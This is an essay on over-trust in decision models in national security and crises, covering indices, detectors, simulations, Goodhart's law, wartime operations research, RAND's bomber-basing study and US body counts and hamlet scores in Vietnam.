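# Over-Trusted Computer Models in National Security and Public Crises

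## Decision models, and what it means to trust one too much

A decision model is a formal procedure, usually a computer program, that turns data and assumptions into an output meant to inform a decision. The output may be a score, an alarm, a map or a curve. Since the Second World War, political and military leaders have consulted such models about bombing campaigns, nuclear alerts, epidemics and a reactor accident, and their staffs can now also ask a general-purpose AI system for advice. Several of these episodes are often cited as examples of people trusting a computer too much, though historians dispute some of them. In at least one, the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, the usual complaint is instead that officials had a model and failed to use it.

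### Four kinds of decision model

An *index* combines many factors, each with its own weight, into one score. According to later accounts, a KGB program of the 1980s expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, publishes many indices that rank countries. Its *Composite indicators of country performance* explains that an index summarises a lot of information in a form anyone can understand, but can mislead and is easy to manipulate. The data may be wrong, or an important factor may be missing. Even with perfect data, the weights are a problem, because they can change the ranking. If one country scores 80 for industry and 40 for its army, and another scores 50 and 65, the first leads 60 to 57.5 with equal weights. If the army counts double, the second leads 60 to 53.3. Measurement cannot determine which weighting is right, and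 the final score does not show which one was used.

A *detector* sorts evidence into signal or no signal, as when a missile-warning system either raises an alarm or stays quiet. Evidence is nearly always a matter of degree, so somebody has to set a threshold that converts it into a yes or a no. *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, by the psychologist Swets (1992), is devoted to this step. A detector will make mistakes even when its sensors are working perfectly. CREATE (2022), a risk-analysis centre at the University of Southern California, gives the example of an algorithm that scores people for a watch list or a no-fly list. However accurate the algorithm, the scores of dangerous and harmless people overlap, so a higher threshold lets more dangerous people through and a lower one catches more harmless people. The rarer the danger, the larger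 the share of alarms that will be false. Where to put the threshold depends on which mistake is worse, and engineers have no special authority to decide that.

A *simulation* represents a mechanism and runs it forward from stated assumptions. An epidemic simulation, for example, spreads an infection through an imaginary population whose members meet at home, at school and at work. Its parameter values, such as how infectious the disease is, may be wrong, its code may contain bugs, or its structure may leave out something that matters, such as people staying at home before they are ordered to. Structural errors are the hardest to see, because the output looks the same with or without them. In *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, a paper from the American defence research institute RAND, Hodges (1991) observed that many modellers write as if only their parameter values were uncertain,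 when a little questioning shows that they have more fundamental problems.

A *statistical forecast* finds a pattern in past data and extends it. For example, an analyst fits a curve to daily deaths and uses it to predict next month's. The forecast is quick to build because it doesn't have to explain why the deaths occur, but for the same reason it will miss any change in the causes. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) makes this point about economic statistics, where even a real pattern depends heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

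Real systems often mix these kinds. An index becomes a detector when someone decides that a score below 40 means danger, and most simulations contain some fitted curves.

With all of these models, the last place an error can enter is in how people read and report the results. Someone briefing a minister may give only the midpoint of a range, or someone writing a summary may leave out a condition. Brewer (1975), in *An Analyst's View of the Uses and Abuses of Modeling for Decisionmaking*, blamed both the users, who did not know how the information in a model had been produced, and the experts who did know but took no responsibility for what became of it.

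### Scenarios, forecasts and validation

One misreading does more damage than the others. A *scenario* shows what would follow if stated assumptions held, and makes no claim that they will. A *forecast* is a statement of what someone expects to happen, so events can later prove it right or wrong. "If nobody changes their behaviour, the hospitals will be full by May" is a scenario, and empty hospitals in May do not refute it if the whole country stayed indoors in April. "The hospitals will be full by May" is a forecast, and it has failed. *Models, Facts, and the Policy Process*, a paper on models in planning disputes, opens with Scrooge in the graveyard, asking the ghost whether he is looking at things that will be or only at things that may be. A leader who never asks that will take a scenario for a prediction. Critics who later mock a scenario because it "did not come true" make the same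 mistake. (A scenario does not escape testing altogether. Where its assumptions did hold, somewhere or for a while, one can check whether the consequences followed.)

*Validation* means testing a model's outputs against outcomes that its builders did not use to build it, because a model with enough adjustable parts will fit any past data. Hodges describes validation of predictive models as gradual, with confidence growing as the predictions pass more tests and more varied ones. Validation also depends on the model's purpose. In *Models in Environmental Regulatory Decision Making* (2007), the National Research Council asks whether a model behaves enough like the real system for the regulatory decision at hand. A model that has predicted hospital admissions very well a week ahead may never have been tested on deaths a year ahead.

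Such records are scarce in war and crisis. A model of nuclear war, for example, can't be tested by fighting the war several times. In *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models*, Bigelow and Davis (2003) write that validation is relatively straightforward where theory is settled and data are reliable, but that military planners often have neither. Hodges called the central models of combat "arguably almost entirely unvalidated" and said most would stay that way.

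Hodges still saw uses for such models, and he gives two examples in which a bad model deserves some trust for one narrow job. JANUS is a combat simulation in which an imaginary weapon works exactly as advertised. Real combat is harsher, so if a weapon does badly in JANUS, there is a fair argument for rejecting it, but doing well there doesn't show that it is worth buying. DRIVE, a program that scheduled repairs for the US Air Force, rested on a model of part failures that decades of data contradicted. Yet early results from a trial at one depot suggested that it scheduled repairs as promised, and the Air Force could check that directly without relying on the failure model.

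### Too much reliance and too little

The vocabulary for misplaced trust comes from research on cockpits and control rooms. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the *use* of automation from its *misuse* (overreliance), its *disuse* (neglect), and its *abuse*, in which designers and managers automate a task without regard for how the people around it will perform. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, illustrates misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automatic navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

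Lee and See also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Historical writing tends to blur the two. A person may trust a system but have no time to use it, or distrust it but have nothing else to go on. Leaders' praise for a computer is therefore weak evidence that they relied on it, and their actions are what count.

*Over-reliance* is giving a model's output more weight than its demonstrated accuracy on that kind of question warrants, and *under-reliance* is giving it less. Following a model's output can therefore be foolish if the model is untested and sensible if it is proven. If a model has no record, its output deserves about as much weight as its assumptions would get if a colleague stated them in a meeting. Under-reliance gets less attention, but it is not a minor problem. Swets, Dawes and Monahan complained in *Better Decisions through Science*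 that statistical aids that could improve yes-or-no diagnoses, in medicine and elsewhere, remained unknown or unused in many fields. Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, because people who have heard too many start to ignore them.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms: a person does the wrong thing because the machine recommended it, or does nothing because the machine raised no alert. Its starkest example is a faulty accounting system, with no AI, that showed money missing from local branches of the British Post Office. 736 sub-postmasters faced wrongful prosecution because the people in charge found it easier to believe that hundreds of them were stealing than that the software was faulty.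 Over-reliance can also have other causes. A cabinet, for example, may rely too heavily on a model because it must decide that night and has no other estimate. Bias *against* automation can also cause harm, as Kahn and colleagues describe in the case of the US Navy's AEGIS air-defence system.

A model can also lose its accuracy because people rely on it. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed this in 1975, after central banks had begun using certain monetary statistics to guide policy. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) reports that in most cases the link between the statistic and inflation broke down once the statistic became a target. The popular version of *Goodhart's law*, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities.

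*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing a measure ever higher does nothing for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that the form depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. If very large gaps are rare enough, a high score still tends to reflect real success. If the distribution has a long tail, so that enormous gaps occur fairly often, the highest scores come mostly from those gaps. The proof treats the goal and the gap as independent, which they seldom are in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption and finds that the nature of the effect stays the same as long as both have thin tails.

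Once officers' careers depend on a number, commanders can infer little about its current accuracy from its good record in earlier years.

### Why a bad outcome proves little

Laboratory researchers usually define over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found that the measures were still fragmented, though most built on that idea. These definitions suit a laboratory, where the experimenter knows the correct answers and can run hundreds of trials, but they are poorly suited to historical cases.

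Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, show that the definition causes trouble even in the laboratory. In some experiments people with AI advice did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they leaned on it too little. Yet most of their losses came from accepting wrong advice, which the usual definition counts as leaning on it too much. Guo and colleagues propose a different yardstick. They define a person's reliance level as

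γ = Pr(the person adopts the advice | the advice differs from the person's own judgement)

and compare it with the γ of an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information. Above that level the person over-relies, below it the person under-relies.

A made-up example shows the difference between over-reliance and failing to tell good advice from bad, which Guo and colleagues treat as separate faults. A general and a warning model disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so one of them is right each time, and the model is right in 70. In 20 of the 100 cases there is a visible sign of trouble, such as a faulty sensor, and the model is right in only two of those. The ideal decision-maker overrides the model in those 20 cases, follows it in the other 80, and gets 18 + 68 = 86 right. A general who overrides the model only ten times is over-relying on it. If all ten overrides fall on cases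 with the warning sign, the general can expect 78 right answers. If two of them fall on cases without the sign, the expected number drops to 75. Of the 11 fewer right answers than the ideal, eight are lost to over-reliance and three to failing to tell good advice from bad.

The ideal decision-maker in this example still gets 14 answers wrong, 12 of them by following the model. Under the usual definition, all 12 count as over-reliance, though nobody with the same information could have done better.

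A disaster shows the historian only one of the many decisions made with a model, and very likely one that went wrong. Reviewers already know the outcome, so a report that contradicted the model now seems obviously important, though on the day it lay in a pile with fifty others. A fair verdict has to rest on what people could have known then about the model's record and the signs of trouble. The same standard applies when things turn out well, since a leader can follow a worthless model and be lucky.

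The well-known cases are also a biased sample, because catastrophes lead to inquiries and memoirs, while a supply model that orders the right number of spare parts does not. Readers can therefore learn a good deal from these cases about how over-reliance happens, but almost nothing about how often it happens.

### Three questions for every case

What output did the model give? What did leaders do because of it? What would they have done without it?

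The first is harder than it sounds, because the original documents often differ from the popular account. Only the original report can show whether a famous number was a forecast or the worst of several scenarios, and what range came with it. The second requires a traceable link from the output to an order or a change of plan, and a briefing that visibly worried everyone present is not enough.

The third is the hardest. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), an experimental paper, explains that nobody can infer reliance from the final choice when a person's first judgement already agrees with the advice. Guo and colleagues therefore count only cases where the two disagree. Experimenters can ask people to decide before seeing the advice, as 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did. (Participants were also novices in 20 of the 22, so the results may not carry over to generals.)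 Presidents do not write down a first judgement for researchers, so the nearest substitutes are drafts and minutes from before the model's output arrived, or the conduct of a comparable government that never saw it. Sometimes the drafts and minutes show that the leader had already decided and wanted a number to support the decision. In that case the leader hardly relied on the model, even if they often cited it in public.

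## Wartime operations research and the RAND study of bomber bases

Some of the best evidence that mathematics can help commanders comes from the Second World War, and most of that mathematics was simple enough to do by hand. The work, which British scientists called *operational research* and Americans came to call *operations research*, used measurement and mathematics to improve military operations already under way. The physicist Patrick Blackett, one of its founders, joined Coastal Command, the part of the Royal Air Force that hunted German submarines, in the spring of 1941. He later moved to the Admiralty, which ran the navy.

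### The depth-charge setting

A depth charge is a bomb that explodes at a preset depth under water. Early in the war, according to Lancaster University, aircrews normally set theirs to 100 or 150 feet. Planners chose these depths by estimating how far a U-boat could dive between sighting the aircraft and the explosion. According to American Heritage's *Scientists At War*, they assumed the U-boat would have two minutes' warning and dive 100 feet. But the attacks were damaging very few submarines.

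Blackett and his colleagues checked the assumption against combat reports and found that it was true on average, but the average was the wrong number to use. If a U-boat had two minutes to dive, the pilot could no longer tell where it was and almost certainly missed. If the crew spotted the aircraft late, the boat was still near the surface and the pilot could aim properly, but the charge exploded far below it. The killing radius of a charge was only about 20 feet, according to HistoryNet.

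Some made-up numbers show why the shallow setting kills more U-boats even if most are deep. Suppose that of 100 U-boats attacked, 60 have dived deep and 40 are near the surface. A deep setting might kill one in 50 of the deep boats and none of the others, for a total of about one. A shallow setting kills none of the deep boats, but if it kills one in eight of those near the surface, the total is five.

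The scientists recommended 25 feet, and Coastal Command agreed. American Heritage reports that captured U-boat crews thought the British had a powerful new explosive. According to HistoryNet, American air attacks immediately became five times as lethal after an equivalent change from 75 feet to 25.

That figure may overstate the scientists' contribution a little, because there really was a new explosive. Baxter, writing on the history of the weapon, counts only one U-boat kill by Coastal Command before 1942 and stresses the introduction of a depth charge filled with Torpex, which was stronger than the old filling. Nobody can now say exactly how much of the improvement came from the explosive and how much from the new depth setting. But a stronger explosive would have done little good 75 feet beneath a submarine, so the argument for the new setting holds even if the factor of five is too high.

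### Why large convoys were safer

Merchant ships crossed the Atlantic in convoys escorted by warships. People had reasonable arguments for keeping convoys small. *Coastal Command's Operational Research Section (CC-ORS)* (wwdeux, 2019) explains that a convoy moves at the speed of its slowest ship, so a small one can often go faster, and that people also argued U-boats would find a small one harder to detect.

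Convoy losses were crippling in the autumn of 1942. An account quoted in *May 1943* (Utopia, You Are Standing in It, 2020) says that analysts already knew that more escorts helped and that about eight hours of air cover a day cut losses by a third. Neither the escorts nor the air cover was certain to arrive in time, so the analysts looked for a change in how convoys were organised that the navy could make quickly.

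Wartime operations researchers made three findings about convoys, according to Weapons and Warfare. U-boats were about as likely to sight a small convoy as a large one. A U-boat's chance of getting through the escorts depended only on the number of escorts per mile of perimeter. A U-boat that got through sank the same number of ships whatever the size of the convoy, because there were always more targets than it could attack.

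Put together, these give a simple model. For a convoy of N ships,

expected share of ships lost = s × p(d) × k / N

where s is the chance of being sighted, p(d) is the chance that a U-boat gets through a screen with d escorts per mile, and k is the number of ships it then sinks. If s and k do not depend on N, doubling the convoy while keeping d the same halves the share lost.

Larger convoys make it easy to maintain or even raise d, the number of escorts per mile of perimeter. If the ships keep their spacing, the convoy's area grows in proportion to the number of ships, N, but its perimeter grows only with the square root of N. If two convoys of 40 ships with six escorts each merge, the new convoy has 80 ships and 12 escorts on a perimeter only 1.41 times as long as each had before, so d rises by 41 per cent. Alternatively, the navy could use nine escorts, which would still keep d slightly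 above its old value, and send the other three elsewhere.

The first finding could be somewhat wrong without changing the model's conclusion. A big convoy is probably somewhat easier to see, but merging convoys would have to double the chance of a sighting to cancel the gain from halving their number. The third finding was less secure because it depended on German tactics. U-boat commanders were slipping inside the screen and picking off single ships. If they had fired salvoes from outside into the mass of ships, a large, dense convoy would have been a better target. Navy analysts considered that danger at the time.

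The findings from past convoys and the geometrical argument made each other more believable, because a pattern in a few dozen convoys might have been luck and the geometrical argument alone might have left something out. The comparison between large and small convoys is better evidence of the effect of convoy size than the steep fall in losses in 1943, when air cover was also increasing.

Some commanders resented this kind of advice. Blackett and his colleague Williams wanted more bombers to patrol the Bay of Biscay for U-boats, but Air Marshal John Slessor opposed them. He later wrote that scientists "must stick to their lasts", according to a Naval Submarine League review of Stephen Budiansky's book on Blackett. Yet Weapons and Warfare notes that Slessor used plenty of calculation in his own paper on the patrols, and that in 1946 he gave Blackett's circle much of the credit for defeating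 the U-boats.

### RAND's first systems analysis

General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, wanted to keep the scientists after the war. Project RAND began in 1946 as a division of the Douglas Aircraft Company, and in 1948 it became an independent non-profit organisation, funded largely by the new US Air Force. *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (Hounshell, 1997) describes its founders' ambition. John Williams, the head of mathematics, argued that science had succeeded with small, isolated parts of warfare and might therefore be able to address warfare as a whole.

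They developed *systems analysis* for this, comparing future forces or policies by their modelled cost and effect. Robert McNamara later brought the method into the Pentagon. The work was much harder than Blackett's, because Blackett could work with known weapons and new combat reports every week, while a study of a future nuclear war had neither. At a planning meeting in December 1946, the statistician Samuel Wilks warned that results would become less reliable the further an analysis moved from hard data about weapons and their effects. His colleagues settled on a view closer to that of Olaf Helmer, who wanted methods for making decisions under uncertainty.

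The first large test went badly. Edwin Paxson led a study of how best to bomb the Soviet Union, and his team finished it in the rush after the 1949 discovery that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb. The study included calculations for more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs, and it recommended a huge fleet of cheap, mass-produced bombers of Second World War type. Air Force officers hated the recommendation. Almost all of them were pilots, and they had hoped for an aircraft far more advanced than anything then flying.

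They had a selfish reason for rejecting the study, but they were right to reject it. Hounshell, drawing on the historian David Jardini, calls it a debacle. Paxson's team had assumed a campaign of a single strike and looked for the most damage per dollar. They had also ignored how little material the United States had for making atomic bombs. If bombs are scarce, a cheap bomber that is easily shot down may be a false economy, since its bomb is lost with it. Trying 400,000 combinations did not correct these errors, because every combination relied on the same faulty assumptions.

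RAND's next big study, of air defence, also failed to produce a workable general method. RAND's managers then gave up on a complete theory of air war and turned to narrower problems where the benefits could be large. One of these was where the Air Force should base its bombers.

### Where to put the bombers

The logician Albert Wohlstetter led the work. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), usually known by its report number, R-266, started from the Air Force's plan for 1956. The main force was about 1,600 B-47s, which could fly out 1,750 nautical miles and return without refuelling. In peacetime most of them would sit on 30 bases in the United States, at least 3,300 miles from Soviet industry. When war began, nearly all the combat-ready B-47 wings would move to bases overseas and fight from there.

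The team compared four ways of closing the distance.

| System | Where the bombers operate in war | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced overseas bases | Close to the Soviet Union | Soviet bombers can easily destroy them on the ground |
| Intermediate overseas bases | Overseas, but further back | Nearly as exposed to atomic attack, and needs more refuelling |
| Air refuelling | The United States, with tanker aircraft | Tankers use up most of the budget |
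| Ground refuelling | The United States, stopping briefly at overseas bases for fuel | Depends on access to many foreign airfields |

The vulnerability calculation followed a Soviet attack step by step. It estimated how large a raid the Soviets could send against a given base, how many of the attacking aircraft would get through the defences, what would be on the base when the bombs fell, how much of it a bomb would wreck, and what the survivors could still do. One 40-kiloton bomb, dropped with ordinary accuracy, would destroy or seriously damage at least 80 per cent of the aircraft exposed on most bases.

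The bombers' survival then depended almost entirely on warning. The United States could lose 75 to 85 per cent of its B-47s and other medium bombers in a surprise attack with 120 bombs on its bases at home, but less than 20 per cent if there was enough warning to fly the aircraft away. Bases overseas would seldom have enough warning, because five-sixths of those planned lay within 100 miles of the sea, where radar coverage was poor, and all the operating bases were within reach of Soviet medium bombers. A small number of bombs on the overseas bases could eliminate most of the force that had survived the attack at home.

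Keeping everything in America and refuelling in the air would have solved that problem, but it would have been expensive. Reaching 3,600 miles with tankers cost three times as much as flying the B-47's normal 1,750, and reaching 5,200 miles cost ten times as much. A refuelling base on the ground added about 15 per cent to the three-year cost of a bomber wing, not counting the cost of defending the base. The air-refuelled system cost 3.2 times as much as the ground-refuelled one for a summer campaign to destroy 80 per cent of a set of Soviet industrial targets.

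Refuelling bases were also hard to attack effectively. A bomber would spend only two or three hours at a base near enemy territory. If the Air Force used many bases, visited them irregularly and set out a few dummy aircraft, the Soviets would probably bomb an empty runway.

The team therefore recommended keeping the bombers at home, refueling them on the ground at overseas bases, and retaining some tankers as a supplement and as insurance against losing those bases. It also proposed a faster evacuation plan, which would be triggered automatically by unidentified aircraft on the radar network. The threshold would be low enough to send the bombers up two or three times a year, so that false alarms would serve as practice.

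Wohlstetter and colleagues wrote that they had no reliable knowledge of what the Soviets would have in 1956, so they checked how far the ranking of the systems depended on the estimate used. Against an attack with 30 bombs and 200 bombers, the advanced overseas system was cheaper than air refuelling but more expensive than ground refuelling. Against 120 bombs and 400 bombers, its cost rose to that of air refuelling, while the cost of the ground-refuelled system barely changed.

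The team also made assumptions that favoured the alternatives. They gave the overseas bases better radar, more defences and dispersed parking, which raised the cost per bomber bought by 30 per cent but cut the cost per surviving bomber by 35 per cent. They also addressed the argument about speed, which mattered most to the Air Force. *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location* (Wohlstetter and Rowen, 1952) had already examined the possibility that a force based overseas could fly more than two and a half times as many strikes in a given period. In R-266 the team assumed that each overseas bomber could fly twice as often, and found that for the same budget the home-based force still destroyed targets faster, because too much of the overseas budget went on supply, defences and bombers that never left the ground.

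The report identified conditions under which its result might fail. Most of the campaigns used one set of industrial targets. Overseas bases had an advantage against armies and supply lines, where targets change quickly, and they would look better in general if Soviet atomic forces turned out much weaker than expected.

### What the Air Force changed

The Air Staff, the Air Force's headquarters staff, asked the original questions in 1951. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) recounts that General Vandenberg, the Chief of Staff, had the work sped up in 1952. A summary followed in March 1953, and the team briefed it widely at headquarters and the commands. A special committee of the Air Staff produced its own analysis that September. The full report did not come out until April 1954, after the team had done most of its persuading.

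A footnote in R-266 says that since early 1954 the Air Force had been moving away from relying solely on overseas operating bases for its medium bombers. It adds that the Air Force now seemed to intend some wings to fly from the United States and stage through bases abroad, which is close to what the team had recommended.

It is harder to say how much of this the study caused. Hounshell believes it probably had more effect on Air Force policy than any other RAND systems study before 1962, but complains that its fame has distorted the history of RAND. Szalai (2014), in *Wor(l)ds of Dr. Strangelove*, is more sceptical, arguing that RAND's ideas about nuclear strategy lasted more because they could support a "scientific" and "rational" story than because they matched reality. He treats the basing study as one of his cases.

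R-266 itself contains some of the best evidence for caution about the study's influence. Wohlstetter and colleagues attributed the changes in the programme to the growing Soviet stockpile, which the Air Force could see for itself. The planned overseas sites already covered most of the regions they wanted, and the heavy bombers were already due to operate from home and stage abroad in much the way the study recommended. Without RAND, the Air Force would probably have moved some way in the same direction. The study may have made it move sooner, and it supplied a detailed case against the two obvious alternatives, pulling back to intermediate bases and buying more tankers.

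The Air Force also did not do everything RAND recommended. In the 1956 report, RAND still judged that a well-planned surprise attack could prevent a sizable American counterattack. It said there were plans to fix most of the weaknesses, "but not enough in any of them". RAND was not a neutral judge of whether its advice had been followed. But if RAND was right, the Air Force was relying on the basing work too little, at least where the remedy was cheap. The new programme would have cost about 5 per cent of what the Air Force already planned to spend on the bombers and their defence.

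### Why this advice deserved some trust

Paxson had asked what the whole bombing force should look like. Wohlstetter's team took the bombers as given and asked only where to base them. This made the analysis easier to check, and pilots did not have to give up aircraft they favoured. Blackett's questions were narrower still, such as what depth setting to use for depth charges, which is a single number. The British government's 1942 "dehousing" paper on bombing cities took on a much broader question when it made predictions about German morale.

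Narrow questions also tend to get quick answers. Coastal Command could change a setting and look at the next few months of attack reports, so a mistake by the scientists would have done little damage and soon shown up. The basing study had no such feedback. Readers could check parts of it, such as distances, tanker costs and how close together aircraft stood on a runway. For the rest, they had to rely on the answer staying the same when the assumptions changed. That is weaker support than a record of correct predictions, but much stronger than Paxson had.

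Access to commanders also mattered. In 1918 Appleyard, a naval reserve officer and peacetime electrical engineer, worked out a mathematical analysis of how to defend ships in convoy. The Admiralty printed it, but according to The Naval Review's *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945*, nobody acted on it, and it lay in the vaults until after the Second World War. Blackett's group worked inside the headquarters that could use its results. Being there also helped the scientists find the right questions. The Naval Submarine League's review quotes Blackett as saying that the research groups mostly found the vital problems themselves rather than getting them from the operational staffs.

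Officers in the 1950s also had other models, some of them more comforting. RAND complained in 1956 that in war games, even at the highest levels, the Soviets usually devastated the United States but failed to prevent a devastating reply, and that people took this as confirmation that the plans were sound. The designers had often fixed the amount of warning in advance, so those games could not reveal a failure of warning. The designers also sent the imaginary attackers straight into the American defences, when a sensible enemy would have flown over, under or around them.

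Wohlstetter's team acknowledged early that some of its own assumptions would not last. A separate paper, *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (Wohlstetter and Hoffman, 1954), warned that the defences recommended for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against a ballistic missile that arrived with almost no warning. Wohlstetter and Hoffman thought the Soviets might have such a missile by the end of the decade.

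## Body counts and hamlet scores in the Vietnam War

Robert McNamara became US Secretary of Defense in 1961 and brought analysts from RAND into the Pentagon. His staff soon had to assess whether the United States was winning in Vietnam, a much broader question than any Blackett's group had tackled. The Americans tried to judge this by counting enemy dead and giving monthly scores to about 12,000 hamlets, the small settlements that made up South Vietnam's villages. The war is now the standard example of leaders trusting numbers too much. Much of that account is right, but historians dispute important parts of it.

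### Why the Americans counted

South Vietnam had no front line, so commanders could not see who was advancing by looking at a map, as they could in a conventional war. Many of the communist guerrillas, whom the Americans called the Viet Cong, were part-time fighters who lived in the villages. *The War in Numbers* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge history of the war, argues that in these conditions the United States was almost bound to rely on statistics. McNamara probably increased that reliance. He had used statistics to help manage air operations in the Second World War, later ran the Ford Motor Company, and had an exceptional memory for figures. But military briefings remained full of statistics long after he left in 1968.

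Assessments made without numbers were not very good either. Belcher writes in *Sensing, Territory, Population* that commanders seldom read the reports American advisers in the provinces typed up before 1967. Some intelligence reports ran to hundreds of pages. Visitors who had seen different parts of the country came back with contradictory impressions. Many advisers were also prejudiced against the Vietnamese, and standard worksheets were partly an attempt to keep those prejudices out of the reports.

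The easiest things to count were actions by the Americans and their allies, such as building fortified hamlets, but these counts were little help in judging whether the enemy was getting weaker. In 1964 American advisers began to judge South Vietnam's coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched each month. According to a Vietnamese officer who commanded the patrols, the crews then went where fishing boats were densest and spent less time where they were more likely to find the enemy.

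Leaders also rejected statistics they disliked. In October 1963 the State Department's intelligence bureau concluded that the war was going badly, using the kind of figures that McNamara treated as authoritative. *The War in Numbers* reports that McNamara was furious and asked the Secretary of State to make sure nothing like it happened again. By December he had admitted that the bureau's conclusion was right.

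### How the body count became a target

In 1966 the United States adopted a strategy of attrition, which meant killing enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them. Mushen and Schroden (2014), in *Are We Winning?*, describe the aim as reaching a "crossover point". In symbols, the Americans wanted

L > R

where L is the enemy's losses in a month and R is the number of new soldiers it recruits locally or sends from North Vietnam. If L stayed above R for long enough, the communist forces would shrink until their leaders gave up.

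The main evidence for L was the *body count*, the number of enemy dead that units reported finding on the battlefield. Mushen and Schroden call it the primary measure of progress from 1966 to 1968. The American headquarters in Saigon, known as MACV, added 28 losses for every 100 known dead, and later 35, to allow for wounded men who would die or be permanently disabled. At the later rate, a report of 1,000 bodies became 1,350 losses.

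Headquarters judged officers by the body counts they themselves reported. Guernica's *Anything That Moves* quotes the scholar Gibson on commanders who set "production quotas" for their units and on how important a high count was for promotion. Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, writes that officers usually held a field command for only six or twelve months. Nobody could build support for a village government and show results in that time, but an aggressive officer could raise the body count. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and Askonas suggests that the count would have stayed useful if MACV could somehow have collected it in secret.

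Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded American forces in the 1991 Gulf War, had led a battalion in Vietnam. He recalled superiors asking for his body count over the radio and telling him to make one up when he said he didn't know it. Men who had served as generals there called the counts "a fake – totally worthless" and "often blatant lies", according to *The War in Numbers*.

Units also counted dead civilians as enemy soldiers. In Operation Speedy Express, the 9th Division under Major General Julian Ewell reported 10,899 Viet Cong killed but recovered only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 dead. Guerrillas may have carried some weapons away, but the gap is hard to explain unless many of the dead were unarmed. Ewell's superiors then promoted him and gave him a higher command.

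Douglas Kinnard surveyed generals who had commanded troops in Vietnam about the rules of engagement, which were meant to protect civilians by limiting when troops could fire. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) reports that only 19 per cent of the generals said the whole chain of command had followed these rules carefully before the My Lai massacre became public in November 1969. Another 15 per cent said the rules had not been particularly considered in the day-to-day war, and the rest chose "fairly well adhered to". These answers make it easier to believe that many of the bodies were civilians, though they don't measure false counting. In 1970 the Army's own general counsel examined the accusation that the body count encouraged troops to break the rules, and found "a certain inescapable logic" in it.

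### Was the total wrong?

Both *The War in Numbers* and Askonas deny that MACV greatly overestimated the enemy's losses. *The War in Numbers* argues that fewer than half of communist soldiers' deaths happened where their opponents could count them. Shells and bombs killed men in places that nobody inspected, disease killed others, and survivors carried bodies away. These uncounted deaths at least roughly balanced the ones that officers invented. Askonas thinks the estimates were probably within 15 or 20 per cent of the truth because the largest share of the count came from artillery and bombing, where he says the assessments were more careful than those of infantry patrols.

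These explanations are hard to reconcile, since one depends on careful assessments of bombed areas and the other on troops seldom being able to visit them. If *The War in Numbers* is right, the total was accurate only because two large errors happened to cancel. Such a figure is of little use for comparing units or months, because the errors need not cancel each time.

The attrition calculation treated enemy losses (L) as something the Americans determined, although the enemy had considerable control over them. This was a worse problem than the accuracy of L. Askonas points out that the Americans vastly underestimated how many casualties the enemy would accept and how far it could control its losses by choosing when to fight. If the communists lost 8,000 men a month and replaced 7,000, they would have passed the crossover point. But if they then avoided battle for a season and cut their monthly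 losses to 5,000, their forces would grow again.

The Pentagon's own systems analysts doubted that attrition could work. Thomas Thayer, who ran the Southeast Asia division of its systems analysis office, later wrote that the strategy had complicated measurement by making the number of communist forces "a prime measure of success or failure". But he thought systems analysis could work in such a war and mostly blamed poor data and analysis. Mushen and Schroden put more of the blame on the strategy, because even a perfect body count would have been the wrong measure of progress against an insurgency.

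### Grading the hamlets

McNamara also wanted to know who controlled the countryside. In October 1966 he asked the CIA for a computerised reporting system, modelled on the US Marines' paper one. Belcher reports that two contractors, Dorothy Clark and Charles Wyman, and the CIA officer George Allen designed and programmed it in two weeks. The *Hamlet Evaluation System*, or HES, was running nationwide by the spring of 1967.

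Each month, an American adviser in each district, helped by Vietnamese officials, graded every hamlet from A (best) to E (worst) on 18 indicators, using written descriptions of the grades. Nine indicators covered security, such as guerrilla attacks and the strength of local defences, and nine covered government, welfare and the economy. On economic improvement, for example, an E meant that no programmes had started, and a C meant that basic ones were under way and people were interested. The system averaged the 18 grades into one. Hamlets under outright communist control went into a separate category, V.

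An average of this kind can give the same grade to hamlets that need quite different help. A hamlet with a D on all nine security indicators and a B on the other nine averages a C, as does a hamlet with 18 Cs. The first is dangerous but has a good school, while the second is mediocre on every indicator.

The advisers had a nearly impossible job. The files listed 11,355 hamlets in 235 districts, so each adviser had to assess about 48 a month, usually without speaking Vietnamese. Villagers had good reason not to talk frankly about guerrillas to a foreign soldier. Advisers also went home after a year, so their successors had to start again.

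*The War in Numbers* identifies two causes of upward bias in the hamlet grades. Both American and Vietnamese officers could influence the grades, and their careers benefited if their areas seemed to be improving. Where the communists had complete control, the South Vietnamese government sometimes did not recognise that a hamlet existed, so it was missing from the count of communist hamlets.

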